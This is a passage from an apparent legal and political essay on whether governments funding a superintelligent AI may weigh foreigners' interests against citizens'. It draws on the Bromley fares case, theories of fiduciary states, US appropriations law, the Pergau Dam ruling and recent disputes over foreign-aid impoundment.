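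The best-known case began in 1981, when the Greater London Council (GLC) cut bus and underground fares and raised the rates to pay for it. Bromley, an outer borough, sued. According to the trade magazine Commercial Motor, Lord Denning said in the Court of Appeal that the cut was "a gift to travellers from outside London", who paid nothing towards it. Some Londoners also lost out, because many pensioners already travelled free but, as an MP pointed out in Hansard (1981), had to pay the higher rates as homeowners.

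The House of Lords also ruled against the GLC in December 1981, in *Bromley v Greater London Council*, which lawyers usually cite by its publication date of 1983. The judges relied partly on the statute, which required the council to promote "integrated, efficient and economic" transport. They took this to mean that London Transport should break even as far as practicable, and they found that the 32 percent fare cut was driven by social policy rather than necessity. According to Commercial Motor, Lord Scarman said that the GLC's reading of the law left out its duty to ratepayers. Lord Diplock objected especially that the scheme would lose London about £50 million in central government grant, so ratepayers would pay far more than passengers gained.

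The GLC drew up a new plan, with consultation and a researched transport strategy, to cut fares by about a quarter. This time the court approved, as Commercial Motor's *Ratepayers pay for election gimmick* reports. A trustee could not have given the trust's money to outsiders, however carefully they researched the gift. The council's duty was weaker, because it had to weigh ratepayers' interests properly against those of passengers but did not have to put ratepayers first.

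The duty was owed to ratepayers, who included businesses with no vote in council elections but not the many voters who paid no rates directly. A national version would protect taxpayers, including foreigners who pay tax, rather than citizens as such.

Under such a duty, officials would struggle to defend option Y, which leaves taxpayers worse off to benefit people who paid nothing. A court could accept option Z as a fair balance because taxpayers get back more than they paid, even though option X would give them more. The council cases could therefore allow a citizens' floor, which private trust law does not.

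The duty still applies. Estates Gazette reports a later ruling that a council's decision can be void if it breaches a fiduciary duty, or something analogous to one, and an interested party challenges it. But Parliament has abolished the auditor's power to surcharge councillors, so they no longer risk a bill like the one Poplar's councillors received.

It is doubtful that the duty reaches national ministers. According to an MP in Hansard (1982), the government's advice after *Bromley* was that the ruling affected only the GLC. In *Regina v Secretary of State ex parte Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough* (1990), councils challenged central government's control over their finances. The House of Lords said it would not interfere with national economic policy outside "the extremes of bad faith, improper motive or manifest absurdity".

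A court applying this test to a national AI programme would probably not call option Y absurd, because that option produces the largest total gain. Taxpayers would do better to argue that Parliament had granted the power, or voted the money, for some other purpose.

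## Can a government owe duties to all of humanity?

American statesmen have usually held that officials owe their loyalty to the nation. Some philosophers and international lawyers say officials also owe loyalty to humanity, and a few treat loyalty to the nation as just a convenient way of serving everyone.

### Government as its citizens' agent

In 1793, with Britain and revolutionary France at war, President Washington declared the United States neutral. Critics objected that Americans owed France gratitude for its help in the American Revolution. Alexander Hamilton, the treasury secretary, answered them in newspaper essays under the pen name Pacificus.

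Hamilton (1793), in *Pacificus No. IV*, accepted that individuals may generously sacrifice their own interests, but thought a nation could rarely justify doing the same. A generous private person generally bears the loss alone, whereas a government's decisions affect millions of living people and usually future generations too.

But Hamilton thought a nation could do another a favour if this required no sacrifice, if it could expect something reasonable in return, or if it did the other nation essential good "without real detriment" to itself. He denied that he was defending an "absolutely selfish" policy and wanted nations to respect justice and good faith. Holloway (2015), in *Alexander Hamilton and American Foreign Policy*, points to Hamilton's praise for France, which had helped the Americans for its own reasons but had not used their desperation to extract humiliating concessions. On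 Holloway's reading, a nation can honourably forgo some advantages.

Hamilton's limits would exclude option Y in the test case, because it leaves the paying state's citizens 2 units worse off. In his next essay, excerpted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Primary Sources from the Early Republic*, he wrote that even the French alliance could not justify asking Americans to sacrifice substantial interests and risk their safety. Option Z is harder to classify. After paying 3 units of tax, citizens are 1 unit better off under Z than with no programme, but 6 units worse off than under option X. Hamilton did not say which comparison shows a "real detriment". If he meant the comparison with no programme, his limits come close to the citizens' floor.

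Hamilton argued that nations should be more careful than individuals because more people's happiness is at stake. But far more people live outside any one nation than inside it. If numbers matter, officials with an AI system that can affect everyone have more reason to consider the rest of the world. To avoid that conclusion, Hamilton needs to add that officials hold their power only for their own nation.

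George Kennan, the diplomat who devised the American policy of containing the Soviet Union, called government "an agent, not a principal" in *Morality and Foreign Policy* (1985). He argued that its first obligation is to the interests of the society it represents, which he listed as military security, the integrity of political life and the well-being of the people. Officials may not substitute their own conscience for the people's, just as a lawyer may not substitute theirs for a client's. Kennan thought these national needs were neither good nor bad, and that anyone who takes office agrees to meet them.

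But a lawyer may give away a client's money if the client says so. The comparison is therefore an objection to a minister ordering option Y out of private conviction, but not to citizens wanting their government to choose it. Kennan objected to governments following the moral impulses of particular groups. A statute that a legislature passes after open debate more plausibly represents the whole society.

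Some of Kennan's other reasons apply poorly to a government with a superintelligent system. He thought that protecting Americans would leave their government hardly any energy for other causes, but such a system would make that much less true. He also held that people are not responsible for failing to bring about a change they had no power to compel, but a state whose system could end malaria everywhere would have that power.

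Kennan's more cautious advice is easier to defend. He pointed out that the strongest moral rules, such as the Ten Commandments, are mostly prohibitions, and he expected morality in foreign policy to work similarly. He also thought a state deserves moral reproach if it refuses to accept that other countries' security needs are as legitimate as its own. His view is roughly "citizens first with limits", but the limits could be demanding, because rivals might reasonably see another country's superintelligence as a threat.

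### What voters will support

Even if officials are free to be generous to foreigners, voters may not let them. In *Liberal Democracy and Cosmopolitan Duty*, Goldsmith (2003) replied to critics who wanted the United States to join more global treaties and intervene against atrocities even at a net cost to Americans. He opposed treaties that a country cannot justify by their benefits at home and humanitarian interventions that cost it money and lives, but he accepted helping foreigners when it also served American interests.

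Philosophers such as Martha Nussbaum had begun to argue that governments, rather than individuals, should bear duties towards the world's poor. People are partial and easily distracted, she argued, and nobody can work out alone who owes what to whom. Goldsmith replied that democratic governments inherit these weaknesses because elected officials depend on the same people. Officials who go far beyond voters' weak concern for foreigners risk their jobs, and constitutional hurdles make such action harder still. In his view, any sensible account of what democracies owe the world has to respect these limits.

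Nussbaum still has a point, because institutions can do things their members would not do alone. Someone who would never give £100 if their neighbours gave nothing might vote for a tax that made everyone give. But this doesn't help much if most voters would still rather keep their £100.

Goldsmith's argument is about what democracies find difficult, and a difficult policy may still be lawful. The political resistance he describes would also be a weak check on a sovereign AI. Weak public support tends to keep foreign aid budgets small because they need approval every year. A sovereign AI would need approval only once, and a government could get it during a brief period of public enthusiasm or inattention. Anyone who shares Goldsmith's worry should therefore want clear public consent before the AI is launched.

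### Is a state like a club?

The agency view less easily explains why citizens themselves should owe so little to outsiders. The philosopher Allen Buchanan took up this question in *The Internal Legitimacy of Humanitarian Intervention* (1999), where he asked whether intervention wrongs the citizens who pay for it and the soldiers who die in it. Most writers on intervention had focused on whether it wrongs the country that foreign troops enter.

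Buchanan traced the belief that officials may serve only their own citizens to a view of the state as a "discretionary association". On this view, a state is like a club that people form for their mutual advantage, and its managers may spend the fees only on members. Buchanan rejected this view. He argued that anyone who believes in universal human rights should also accept a limited duty to help ensure that all people live under institutions that protect those rights, and that people cannot escape this duty by forming a club. Since states are among the few bodies that can do much to fulfil this duty, officials who spend money on protecting foreigners' rights may be helping citizens meet a duty they already have.

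The duty Buchanan defends covers basic rights and does not require ruinous sacrifices. If the 60 units that option Y gives to foreigners come from ending slavery and famine, a German or American official could use his argument to defend the 2-unit loss to citizens. The official could not use it if the 60 units come from making comfortable people abroad more comfortable, although equal weighting would treat the two cases alike.

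In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), the philosopher Robert Goodin gave other arguments against seeing the state as a club for mutual advantage. States often treat their own citizens worse than foreigners. A government may conscript its citizens or take their land for a road, but it may not do these things to people living abroad. Such a club would also have little reason to support members who were severely disabled from birth and could never contribute.

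Goodin argues that everyone has the same general duties to everyone else, and that people meet these duties better by dividing up the work. Hospital patients do better with a doctor of their own than if every doctor split their time equally among all the patients. Swimmers on a beach leave rescues to the lifeguard, but if the lifeguard is missing, the other strong swimmers have to go in. States likewise look after their own citizens because that is their share of the work. When a state cannot protect its people, or when refugees have no state, the duty falls on others who can help.

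A state with the only superintelligent system would resemble the only strong swimmer on the beach. This would greatly weaken Goodin's reason for favouring compatriots, but might not eliminate it, because foreign governments may know better what their own people need, and the state could give them access to the system instead of deciding everything itself.

In *International Law*, Posner (2006) lists three constraints on "global welfarism", the view that international law should advance the well-being of everyone in the world: people in different places want different things, governments serve their people imperfectly, and states find it hard to act together. He thinks the first explains why the world has separate states at all. A superintelligence might make it easier for states to act together, but it would not make people in different countries want the same laws.

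Goodin's theory is the closest of these to equal weighting, because everyone counts the same before anybody divides up the work. But it does not give an official the legal power to change that division. A minister who wants to change it should ask the legislature, just as a doctor who believes another ward needs her more should ask the hospital before she leaves her patients.

### States as fiduciaries of humanity

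The legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent argue that international law already makes serving outsiders part of a government's job. They set out the theory in their book *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016). *The Internal Morality of International Law* (Fox-Decent and Criddle 2018) restates its main steps.

Fox-Decent and Criddle begin with the principle that nobody may dictate terms to an equal. If two neighbours disagree about a boundary, neither may impose an answer, even a reasonable one. A state solves this problem by making rules for both. But the state could now bully both neighbours, so its power needs a justification. Fox-Decent and Criddle argue that international law entrusts public power to states on the condition that states use it on behalf of every person subject to it. A state's authority comes from this grant, whether or not the people it governs ever agreed to it.

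Under this condition, any public act must make sense as something the state did on behalf of the people subject to it. Health warnings on cigarette packets pass this test, even though they limit the manufacturers' freedom of expression, because the government can give a public reason that applies to everyone. Torture fails because no state can sensibly claim to torture people on their own behalf. States must also resist corruption, treat like cases alike and have due regard for people's legitimate interests.

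None of this depends on citizenship. An earlier article, *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights* (Fox-Decent and Criddle 2009), derived human rights from a state's relationship with both the citizens and the noncitizens subject to its power. Those noncitizens include tourists visiting the state and terrorism suspects it holds in prisons abroad.

They treat refugees as a special case. In their view, states hold the surface of the earth jointly, as stewards for humanity. If every state could turn refugees away, a person who fled her country would be trespassing wherever she stood, and nobody could claim that the division of the world into territories served her. They conclude that states must protect people who would face persecution if sent back. In a lecture described in William & Mary Law School's *Fiduciaries of Humanity*, Criddle used this reasoning to argue that Jordan, Lebanon and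 Turkey had to admit Syrian refugees who reached their borders, although none of the three was a full party to the treaties that require it.

Fox-Decent and Criddle use "fiduciary" for any relationship in which one party holds entrusted power over another's interests. They look to international law for the duties that follow, and they do not want to apply the private law of trusts to governments.

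### Would a worldwide system make everyone its subject?

A state can affect people without governing them. When the US central bank raises interest rates, borrowers in Brazil may suffer, but they are not subject to American power the way a prisoner is. A genie that designed a vaccine and published the recipe would likewise help people abroad without governing them. But officials who used a system to run foreign power grids or enforce rules in foreign cities would be governing the people there.

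Fox-Decent and Criddle draw a similar conclusion about military force. They suggest that a state attacking an armed group inside another country temporarily takes the place of the local government and should accept that government's duty to respect the right to life. They admit that the law has not clearly adopted this position. By analogy, a state whose AI took over public functions abroad would acquire duties to the people it governed there.

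Their account of domination, which they define as subjection to another's arbitrary will, supports a much broader answer. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could become cruel at any time. A sovereign AI that could override anybody on earth, and that nobody could check, would dominate everybody from the day officials switched it on, however generous its goal.

This answer may be too broad, though. A few states have long had enough nuclear weapons to kill people almost anywhere, but lawyers do not usually conclude that everyone is under those states' jurisdiction. Actual control over people or places is a safer basis for a legal claim than the ability to harm them.

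The 2016 book also says that states may not unilaterally adopt policies whose side effects damage the rights or claims of justice of foreigners they do not govern. That would rule out option X if the system poisoned a neighbour's rivers, but not the ordinary version, which harms nobody. To challenge the ordinary version on this basis, foreigners would first have to show that justice entitles them to a share of the gains.

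Even if a worldwide system made everyone subject to the paying state, it would not follow that the state must give everyone's interests equal weight. France must protect a tourist's life and give her a fair trial if the police arrest her, but it need not pay her a pension. Fox-Decent and Criddle want to secure people's equal freedom, which is different from maximizing their total welfare. Their theory could even count against option Y, because taxpayers who lose 2 units might complain that officials are using them as a mere means to benefit others. The officials would need a public justification they could offer those taxpayers.

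### Critics in the *McGill Law Journal*

In 2018 the *McGill Law Journal* published several responses to the book. In one of them, *The Private Law State*, Davis (2018) extends to international law his earlier doubt about domestic fiduciary duties: calling somebody a fiduciary does not show who the beneficiaries are. Company directors generally owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, not to everyone the company affects. A state could likewise be a loyal agent of its citizens alone, a position that Buchanan had described and rejected in a later book. States might also resemble landowners, who may use their property for their own purposes and exclude others.

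Davis thinks Fox-Decent and Criddle can conclude that governments owe duties to all of humanity only by adding premises from moral philosophy, such as the rule about side effects on foreigners. He also asks why international law should center on human rights and security rather than human welfare. Equal weighting depends on that choice, and calling a government a fiduciary cannot settle it.

Fox-Decent and Criddle reply that they never expected the concept of a fiduciary alone to settle such questions. They offer an interpretation of existing international law and argue that their principles best explain rules such as the ban on torture. This is a fair answer to Davis, but it makes the theory less useful to anyone who wants a humanity-wide mandate. States have not settled on a rule for sharing the gains from superintelligence, so there is little existing law on that subject for the theory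 to explain.

In *Preface*, his introduction to the symposium, Mégret (2018) describes duties to humanity at large as the radical part of the book, since most liberal theorists already agree that states should serve their own populations. He thinks the theory is most convincing where lawyers already accept the obligation and least convincing where it would add a new one.

He also doubts that a state can be loyal to both its own people and the world's people when their interests clash. Fox-Decent and Criddle ask for "due regard", but this standard does not specify how much regard each group deserves. One minister might study foreigners' interests carefully and choose option X, another might study them just as carefully and choose Y, and both could say they had shown due regard.

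Fox-Decent and Criddle come closest to answering this question in their reply to Kimberley Trapp and Edmund Robinson. They point out that international law already requires states to balance duties to their own people against duties to foreigners, for instance in war and refugee protection. A state that attacks an armed group abroad should be ready to show that it used the least harmful means available and harmed civilians no more than strictly necessary. Officials could apply a similar rule to an AI system that threatened to hurt people abroad, but the rule would not settle how to divide benefits.

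Mégret has a different worry about generous states. Colonial powers also claimed to be guardians of the peoples they ruled, and he imagines the recipients of such care asking, "Who asked you to have fiduciary duties towards me?" Catalans who want independence would not stop wanting it just because Madrid proved to be a good trustee. People abroad might feel the same about an AI that another country instructed to look after them. Option Y would give them 60 units of welfare but no say in what the system did.

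In response to Davis, Fox-Decent and Criddle accept that good behaviour may not be enough to make a state legitimate if it gained its authority through conquest or colonial annexation. They also accept that institutions other than states may hold authority under international law. A humanity-wide mandate could avoid part of Mégret's objection if foreigners helped to write it.

Criddle reports that several courts, including the Supreme Court of Canada in 2020, have cited the pair's earlier article applying the theory to peremptory norms, the rules of international law that no state may set aside. But these norms prohibit extreme abuses such as torture and slavery. A judge could find the theory helpful in such cases without accepting that a government must share its AI system's benefits with the world.

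### Duties to consult and cooperate

In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), the international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti argues for more limited duties. He compares a modern state to the owner of a small apartment in a crowded building, whose decisions constantly affect the neighbours. Foreigners have no vote in the decisions that affect them, and every state excludes everyone else from the part of the earth's resources it controls. He concludes that governments must consider foreigners' interests, give them some opportunity to be heard and explain decisions that affect them.

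Benvenisti still lets governments prefer their own citizens when citizens' and foreigners' interests really conflict. The duty is stronger when helping foreigners takes nothing from citizens. Suppose the system found a variant of option X that gave citizens the same 10 units before tax and foreigners 5 instead of none. Officials would have to choose the variant, but they would not have to move from X to Z, because citizens would lose 6 units. The duty he describes is weaker than equal weighting, and it does not require even the version with a citizens' floor. It would still oblige the government to hear from people abroad before setting the system's goal.

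Fox-Decent and Criddle's principle against dictating terms to equals may require more than a hearing. They apply it to relations between states as well as between individuals. States that disagree should negotiate in good faith and, if necessary, turn to an impartial arbitrator or court. They developed this idea in a 2019 article, *Mandatory Multilateralism*, and have since written a book on it, *Mandatory Cooperation under International Law* (2026).

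If setting the goal of a worldwide AI system counts as dictating terms to other states, the principle against doing so applies whatever the goal. A government that ordered the system to weigh everyone's interests equally would still have decided alone how those interests should count. It would have to negotiate the goal with other states, which might prefer something else, such as a guarantee that the system would never operate on their territory.

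The paying state could answer that its AI programme is an internal matter. The principle that bars it from dictating terms abroad also bars other states from interfering in its affairs. This answer is plausible for a genie that works on domestic problems, but much less so for a sovereign that acts all over the world. Even where a state must negotiate, international law does not generally oblige it to reach an agreement. If the talks failed and the state refused arbitration, its officials would again decide for themselves, with only the powers their own law gave them.

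## May taxpayers' money be spent for the good of foreigners?

Officials need money and legal permission to spend it before they can build an AI system for anybody. Governments have spent taxes on foreigners for more than two centuries, usually without much legal difficulty. Legal problems arise when officials spend money on a purpose other than the one the legislature approved. The rule against doing so can help foreigners as well as hurt them.

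### The "general Welfare of the United States"

The US Constitution lets Congress raise taxes to pay debts and to "provide for the common Defence and general Welfare of the United States". Read literally, the last four words seem to exclude spending for the sake of people elsewhere. Congress faced the question within five years of its first meeting.

In 1793 thousands of people fled the revolution in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, for American ports. A relief committee in Baltimore asked Congress for help. *On the Memorial of the Relief Committee of Baltimore* records the House of Representatives' debate of January 1794, in which James Madison objected that "Charity is no part of the legislative duty of the government." Samuel Dexter thought nobody could pretend that the grant was for the general welfare. Elias Boudinot replied that Congress already paid for pensions,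 prisoners and relief to Native Americans, and that France was an ally. Madison answered that the law of nations covered those cases but not this one, though he supposed that Congress could find another way to help.

A month later, Congress passed an act, in *Private Acts of the Third Congress of the United States*, that let the president spend up to $15,000 on refugees in the country who needed support. The act provisionally charged the money to France, and the aid would stop after six months unless France agreed to the charge. On paper, this was closer to a loan than a gift, and the United States still owed France money from the Revolutionary War.

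The distinction soon blurred. The House of Representatives' *Relief to Savannah* shows that in 1796 William Smith cited the Saint-Domingue relief as a precedent when he asked for help for Savannah, Georgia, after a terrible fire. The House refused, so the French refugees received more help from the Treasury than the American citizens in Savannah did.

An earthquake in Venezuela in March 1812 killed an estimated 15,000 to 20,000 people, according to the history blog post *April 29, 1812* (2012). Congress authorised $50,000 for provisions and charged nobody for them. The House approved the sum by 45 votes to 29, and Madison, by then president, signed the Act. This aid is the better precedent for a mandate to serve all of humanity, but an imperfect one, because it was also a friendly gesture to a republic that had just declared independence from Spain.

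For more than a century, Congress largely settled such questions itself. Madison held that it could spend only to carry out its other listed powers, such as raising armies. Alexander Hamilton thought it could also spend for other purposes, provided they were general and not local. In *United States v. Butler* (1936) the Supreme Court adopted Hamilton's view, although it struck down the farm programme in that case for intruding on the powers of the states. A year later, in *Helvering v. Davis*, the Court upheld federal old-age pensions. Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that Congress decides what counts as general welfare, unless its choice is clearly wrong or "a display of arbitrary power". By 1987 the Court was doubting whether judges should enforce the general-welfare limit at all.

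None of these cases concerned foreigners, but Congress has funded foreign aid continuously since the 1940s, generally on the ground that it serves American interests. The news organisation ProPublica, for instance, describes the US Agency for International Development (USAID) as a way to promote American diplomacy and soft power. A court that followed *Helvering* would almost certainly accept a similar finding in support of option Y, for example that a less desperate world is safer for Americans.

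A statute would be harder to defend if Congress openly declared in it that the 2 units Americans lose under Y do not matter. Judges defer to Congress's opinion about the welfare of the United States, and here Congress would have offered none. Its lawyers could rely on its powers over treaties and foreign commerce instead, but it would be simpler to include a finding that Y serves the welfare of the United States.

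### What did Congress vote the money for?

The Constitution also forbids drawing money from the Treasury without an appropriation. The purpose statute, 31 U.S.C. 1301(a), which dates back to 1809, lets officials apply appropriations "only to the objects for which the appropriations were made".

Congress cannot list every cable and desk that an agency will need. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), an audit agency that works for Congress, therefore has a "necessary expense" test for things that an appropriation does not mention:

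1. The expense must have a logical relationship to the appropriation, which means that it helps to carry out the purpose Congress funded.
2. No law may prohibit it.
3. It must not fall within some other appropriation or funding scheme.

The GAO interprets "necessary" broadly and usually accepts an agency's reasonable view of what helps its work. The third condition is stricter, because if Congress has created a specific fund for something, the agency cannot pay for it from general funds, even when the specific fund is empty.

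Suppose Congress votes money for national defence, the Defense Department uses it to build the system in the test case, and an official then instructs the system to weigh everyone equally. Building the system probably passes the test, but running it may not. Suppose the 60 units abroad under option Y come from managing foreign hospitals and power grids. The GAO might accept that doing this work in a fragile allied country helps to prevent a war. But a system that weighs everyone equally would choose projects by total welfare, so many of them would help defence only by chance.

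Such spending would probably fail the third condition anyway, because Congress funds foreign aid separately and gives the Pentagon its own modest humanitarian account. In 1984 the GAO found that the US military had misused its operating funds by using them to train Honduran troops and aid civilians during exercises in Honduras, because Congress had provided other funds for that sort of work.

Option X could fail too if Americans get their 10 units from cheaper groceries, which aren't national defence either. The purpose statute requires money to be spent on what Congress chose, and doesn't itself favour citizens over foreigners.

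An official might try to avoid these limits by pointing out that appropriations law governs how money is spent, not who benefits. The tax in the test case is 3 units under every option, and changing the system's goal might cost no more than typing a sentence. This argument works when the same work serves two purposes. A vaccine that protects soldiers also protects everybody else, and the Pentagon need not keep it secret to stay within the law. The argument fails if the system uses most of its computing time on foreign hospitals, because defence money is then paying for electricity used for something other than defence.

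Spending for the wrong purpose can also breach the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend or commit more than an appropriation contains, or to do so before Congress has approved the money. If no other fund could lawfully have paid for the foreign hospitals, the amount available for them was zero, so any spending on them broke the Act. The agency must then report the breach to Congress and the president. Those responsible risk suspension without pay or dismissal and, if they acted knowingly and wilfully, a fine of up to $5,000 or two years in prison. No official is known to have gone to prison for it. The Act still features in disputes, including one over emergency funding in the GAO's *Application of the Antideficiency Act*, a November 2026 decision.

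### The Pergau Dam

In 1988 two British companies, Balfour Beatty and GEC, hoped to build a hydroelectric dam on the Pergau river in Malaysia with British aid. A 1980 statute allowed the foreign secretary to give aid "for the purpose of promoting the development or maintaining the economy" of another country, or to promote the welfare of its people.

According to the High Court's *R v Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1994), officials from the Overseas Development Administration (ODA), the government's aid department, spent three days in Malaysia in March 1989 assessing the planned dam. On the third day Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, offered her Malaysian counterpart, Mahathir Mohamad, up to £68.25 million, subject to a full economic appraisal. The companies were then asking £316 million, and the ODA's team considered the project economically "marginal". By the end of the month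 the price had risen to £397 million. An ODA economist wrote on 14 April that the dam was now clearly uneconomic, and three days later the government sent Malaysia a formal written offer.

The figures kept getting worse. In 1990 the ODA concluded that the dam would be "a very bad buy". By January 1991 it put the price at £417 million and the British contribution at £108 million. It expected Malaysians to pay £100 million more for their electricity over 35 years than with cheaper alternatives.

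Sir Tim Lankester, the ODA's most senior official, advised against the project on 5 February 1991. As accounting officer, he answered personally to Parliament for the department's spending, and two days later he asked for a ministerial direction if the aid was to go ahead. He regarded the project as "an abuse of the aid programme" and thought funding it would contradict what ministers had told Parliament about the purpose of the aid budget. Douglas Hurd, the foreign secretary, approved the aid on 26 February and issued the direction in July. He believed that breaking Thatcher's promise would damage Britain's reputation as a friend and trading partner. The cost to Britain eventually rose to £234 million, according to *R v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs*, Olowofoyeku's study of the case.

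The World Development Movement, a pressure group that campaigned for better aid, took Hurd to court and won in November 1994. The two judges accepted that a foreign secretary may consider diplomacy and trade, but only if the project has a development purpose, and held that courts decide whether it has one. Lord Justice Rose found the dam "so economically unsound that there is no economic argument in favour" of it. Because the dam had no development purpose, Hurd's other reasons could not make the decision lawful.

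So the aid broke the law because it did too little for foreigners. Parliament had given Hurd the power to help other countries develop, and he had used it to protect British interests. An official who chose option X under a statute like this would be in an even weaker position, because X does nothing for anyone abroad. Option Y could be lawful even though it leaves British citizens 2 units worse off, because the statute has no citizens' floor.

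Olowofoyeku thinks the judges went too far. The word "sound" does not appear in the statute, Malaysia did need electricity, and nobody would have doubted the purpose if Britain had paid for gas turbines. Mahathir considered the dam an excellent buy because Malaysia was getting a large grant. Jonathan Sumption, later a Supreme Court judge, complained that the court had taken over the minister's policy decision. These are good reasons for judges to be wary of ruling on whether an aid project is worth its cost. They don't support option X, because a benefit that never leaves Britain doesn't develop another country on any reading of the statute.

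The ruling did not stop the dam. In December 1994, as Hansard (1994) reports, Hurd told the House of Commons that he would not appeal and would pay the remaining sums with money that Parliament voted outside the 1980 Act. Officials had found three more projects that might have the same defect (a metro in Ankara, a television studio in Indonesia and a flight information scheme in Botswana), and he would fund those the same way. This freed £34.5 million that year and £31 million the next for other aid, but the £24 million already spent on Pergau did not go back to the aid budget. Hurd insisted, correctly, that the court had ruled only that Britain could not pay for the dam under the 1980 Act, not that it should not pay at all. Parliament then approved the new funding without protest, which made it lawful to pay for the same dam.

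### Aid that Congress voted and officials withheld

In the United States, the recent disputes are about officials who refused to spend money on foreigners after Congress had told them to. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel funds must ask Congress and may hold the money for 45 days while Congress decides. If Congress doesn't pass a bill cancelling the funds, the president must release the money. In July 2025 Congress passed such a bill, cancelling about $9 billion, most of it foreign aid. It was the first such law a president had obtained under the Act since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025).

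In late August 2025 President Trump asked Congress to cancel another $4.9 billion of foreign aid. The money would expire on 30 September, before the end of the 45 days Congress had to consider the request, so it could lapse unspent if Congress did nothing. No president had tried this manoeuvre, known as a pocket rescission, for nearly 50 years. The Washington Examiner's *Trump attempts pocket rescission to cut $4.9 billion in foreign aid* (2025) lists $3.2 billion for development programmes and $900 million for the United Nations among the cuts.

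Aid organisations were already in court over frozen funds. On 3 September a federal district court ordered the government to commit roughly $10.5 billion of expiring aid, including $4 billion of the money that Trump wanted to cancel (Supreme Court, *Department of State, et al. v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition, et al*, 2025). The other $900 million he wanted to cancel, for the UN and similar bodies, was not part of the case (Roll Call, 2025). An appeals court left the order in place, but the Supreme Court suspended it on 26 September.

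The majority thought the government had made a strong enough preliminary case that the 1974 Act prevents private organisations from suing to enforce spending laws in this way. It also gave weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs. Justice Elena Kagan dissented. Howe (2025) reports in *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to withhold billions in foreign-aid funding* that Kagan wanted the lower courts to consider such an important question first. The Court did not decide whether pocket rescissions are legal, but the funds expired four days later.

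Congress approved foreign aid again for 2026, and Trump signed the law. Congress refused his officials' request for permission to close USAID, and it set out how much the State Department should spend and on what, including $9.4 billion for global health. *A Huge Grab of Power* (Barry-Jester, 2026) reports that by June officials had made little or no effort to spend $524 million meant for family planning, $165 million for nutrition and $109 million for neglected tropical diseases. *Congressional Opposition to Close Out Use of $19.2 Billion USAID Funds* (Miolene, 2026) reports that USAID had meanwhile told Congress it had up to $19.2 billion for closing out old aid awards, including $2 billion for global health and $1.2 billion for development.

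On 25 September 2026, with five days left in the financial year, Trump announced a second pocket rescission. It covers more than $800 million and this time mainly targets domestic spending, according to *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (Freking, 2026). Four days later, the GAO repeated its view in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) that a president may not hold money past its expiry date.

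The law remains unsettled. In October the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank critical of the cuts, noted in *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds* that no court had upheld a pocket rescission on the merits and that a challenge to the second one was under way. A separate suit over the mass termination of aid grants and contracts continues after a judge dismissed three claims but let 15 go ahead, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Can't Dodge Claims Over Slashed Foreign Aid*.

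Congress could therefore fund an AI system and order it to give everyone's interests equal weight, yet still not get the system it voted for. Officials who disliked the mandate could delay the launch until the funding expired. If anyone sued, the government would argue that a system operating abroad is a matter of foreign affairs, an area where the Supreme Court has just shown more sympathy for the president.

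### Who could object?

If an American official instead spent defence money on option Y, in clear breach of the purpose statute, taxpayers would have the most obvious grievance, but they almost certainly couldn't sue. In *Frothingham v. Mellon* (1923), Harriet Frothingham challenged a federal programme to reduce deaths among mothers and babies, arguing that it would raise her taxes. The Supreme Court answered that her interest in the Treasury's money was shared with millions of others and was "comparatively minute and indeterminable".

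*Flast v. Cohen* (1968) created an exception that lets taxpayers challenge a programme Congress creates under its taxing and spending power, if the programme breaches a specific constitutional limit on that power. The Court has found only one such limit, the ban on establishing a religion. In *Hein v. Freedom From Religion Foundation* (2007), it refused to let taxpayers challenge spending that the executive had chosen by itself. The exception would not allow a suit against the official who orders Y, because the spending would not establish a religion and the executive, not Congress, would have chosen it.

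Organisations that lose a grant or contract have a much more concrete injury, which is why the aid groups could sue in 2025. American standing rules thus tend to favour people who want the government to spend money on foreigners over people who want it to stop. The Supreme Court's order has made that advantage less useful.

English courts are more willing to hear such challenges. Olowofoyeku recounts how in the 1980s a Mr Smedley was able to challenge a payment of more than £121.5 million to what is now the European Union simply as a taxpayer, although he lost. The judges heard the World Development Movement's case, though it did not sue as a taxpayer, because the issue was important, the group knew the subject and probably nobody else would have brought the claim. They also noted that it sought to represent people in developing countries who might have received the money instead. Olowofoyeku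 objects that if this group could sue, so could anyone in the country. Such broad access to the courts may be an advantage for a humanity-wide mandate, since few people in the paying state would have a personal stake in how well that state treated foreigners.

Auditors do not need a personal stake. But the executive can ignore the GAO's opinions, as it did when it repeated the pocket rescission. The 1974 Act lets the head of the GAO sue to release money that officials are withholding, but this power does not cover money they have spent on the wrong thing.

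If a British minister proposes spending that is irregular, improper, unworkable or poor value, the accounting officer has to object before the money is spent and ask for a written direction. The minister can still go ahead by giving one, although it cannot make unlawful spending lawful. The minister then takes responsibility, and the accounting officer sends the papers to the head of the National Audit Office, who can alert Parliament.

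At Pergau this safeguard worked badly. By Hurd's account, Lankester had questioned the dam's economics, not its legality. Statewatch's *UK* recounts that the National Audit Office did not publish its report on Lankester's objection until October 1993, two years after construction had begun. Departments now usually publish ministerial directions much sooner. Hurd did not have to repay anything, though opposition MPs complained that a councillor in his position would have been surcharged.

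German officials face a more personal risk. Section 266 of the Criminal Code punishes *Untreue*, or breach of trust, with up to five years in prison, or up to ten in especially serious cases. The offence covers people who have a duty to look after someone else's assets, breach it and cause a financial loss. When the assets are public funds, lawyers call it *Haushaltsuntreue*, or budgetary breach of trust. Anyone can file a complaint, and prosecutors must normally investigate if they have grounds for suspicion. Ministers can be convicted too. A court in Koblenz sentenced Ingolf Deubel, a former finance minister of Rhineland-Palatinate, to prison over public money for a leisure park at the Nürburgring racetrack.

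A conviction requires more than breaking a budget rule, though. In 1997 the Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a theatre director in Stuttgart who had overspent his budget. It held that overspending can be a criminal loss if, for example, it forces the state into heavy borrowing or seriously restricts parliament's freedom to decide. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court told criminal courts to establish the loss separately from the breach of duty and, as a rule, to put a figure on it.

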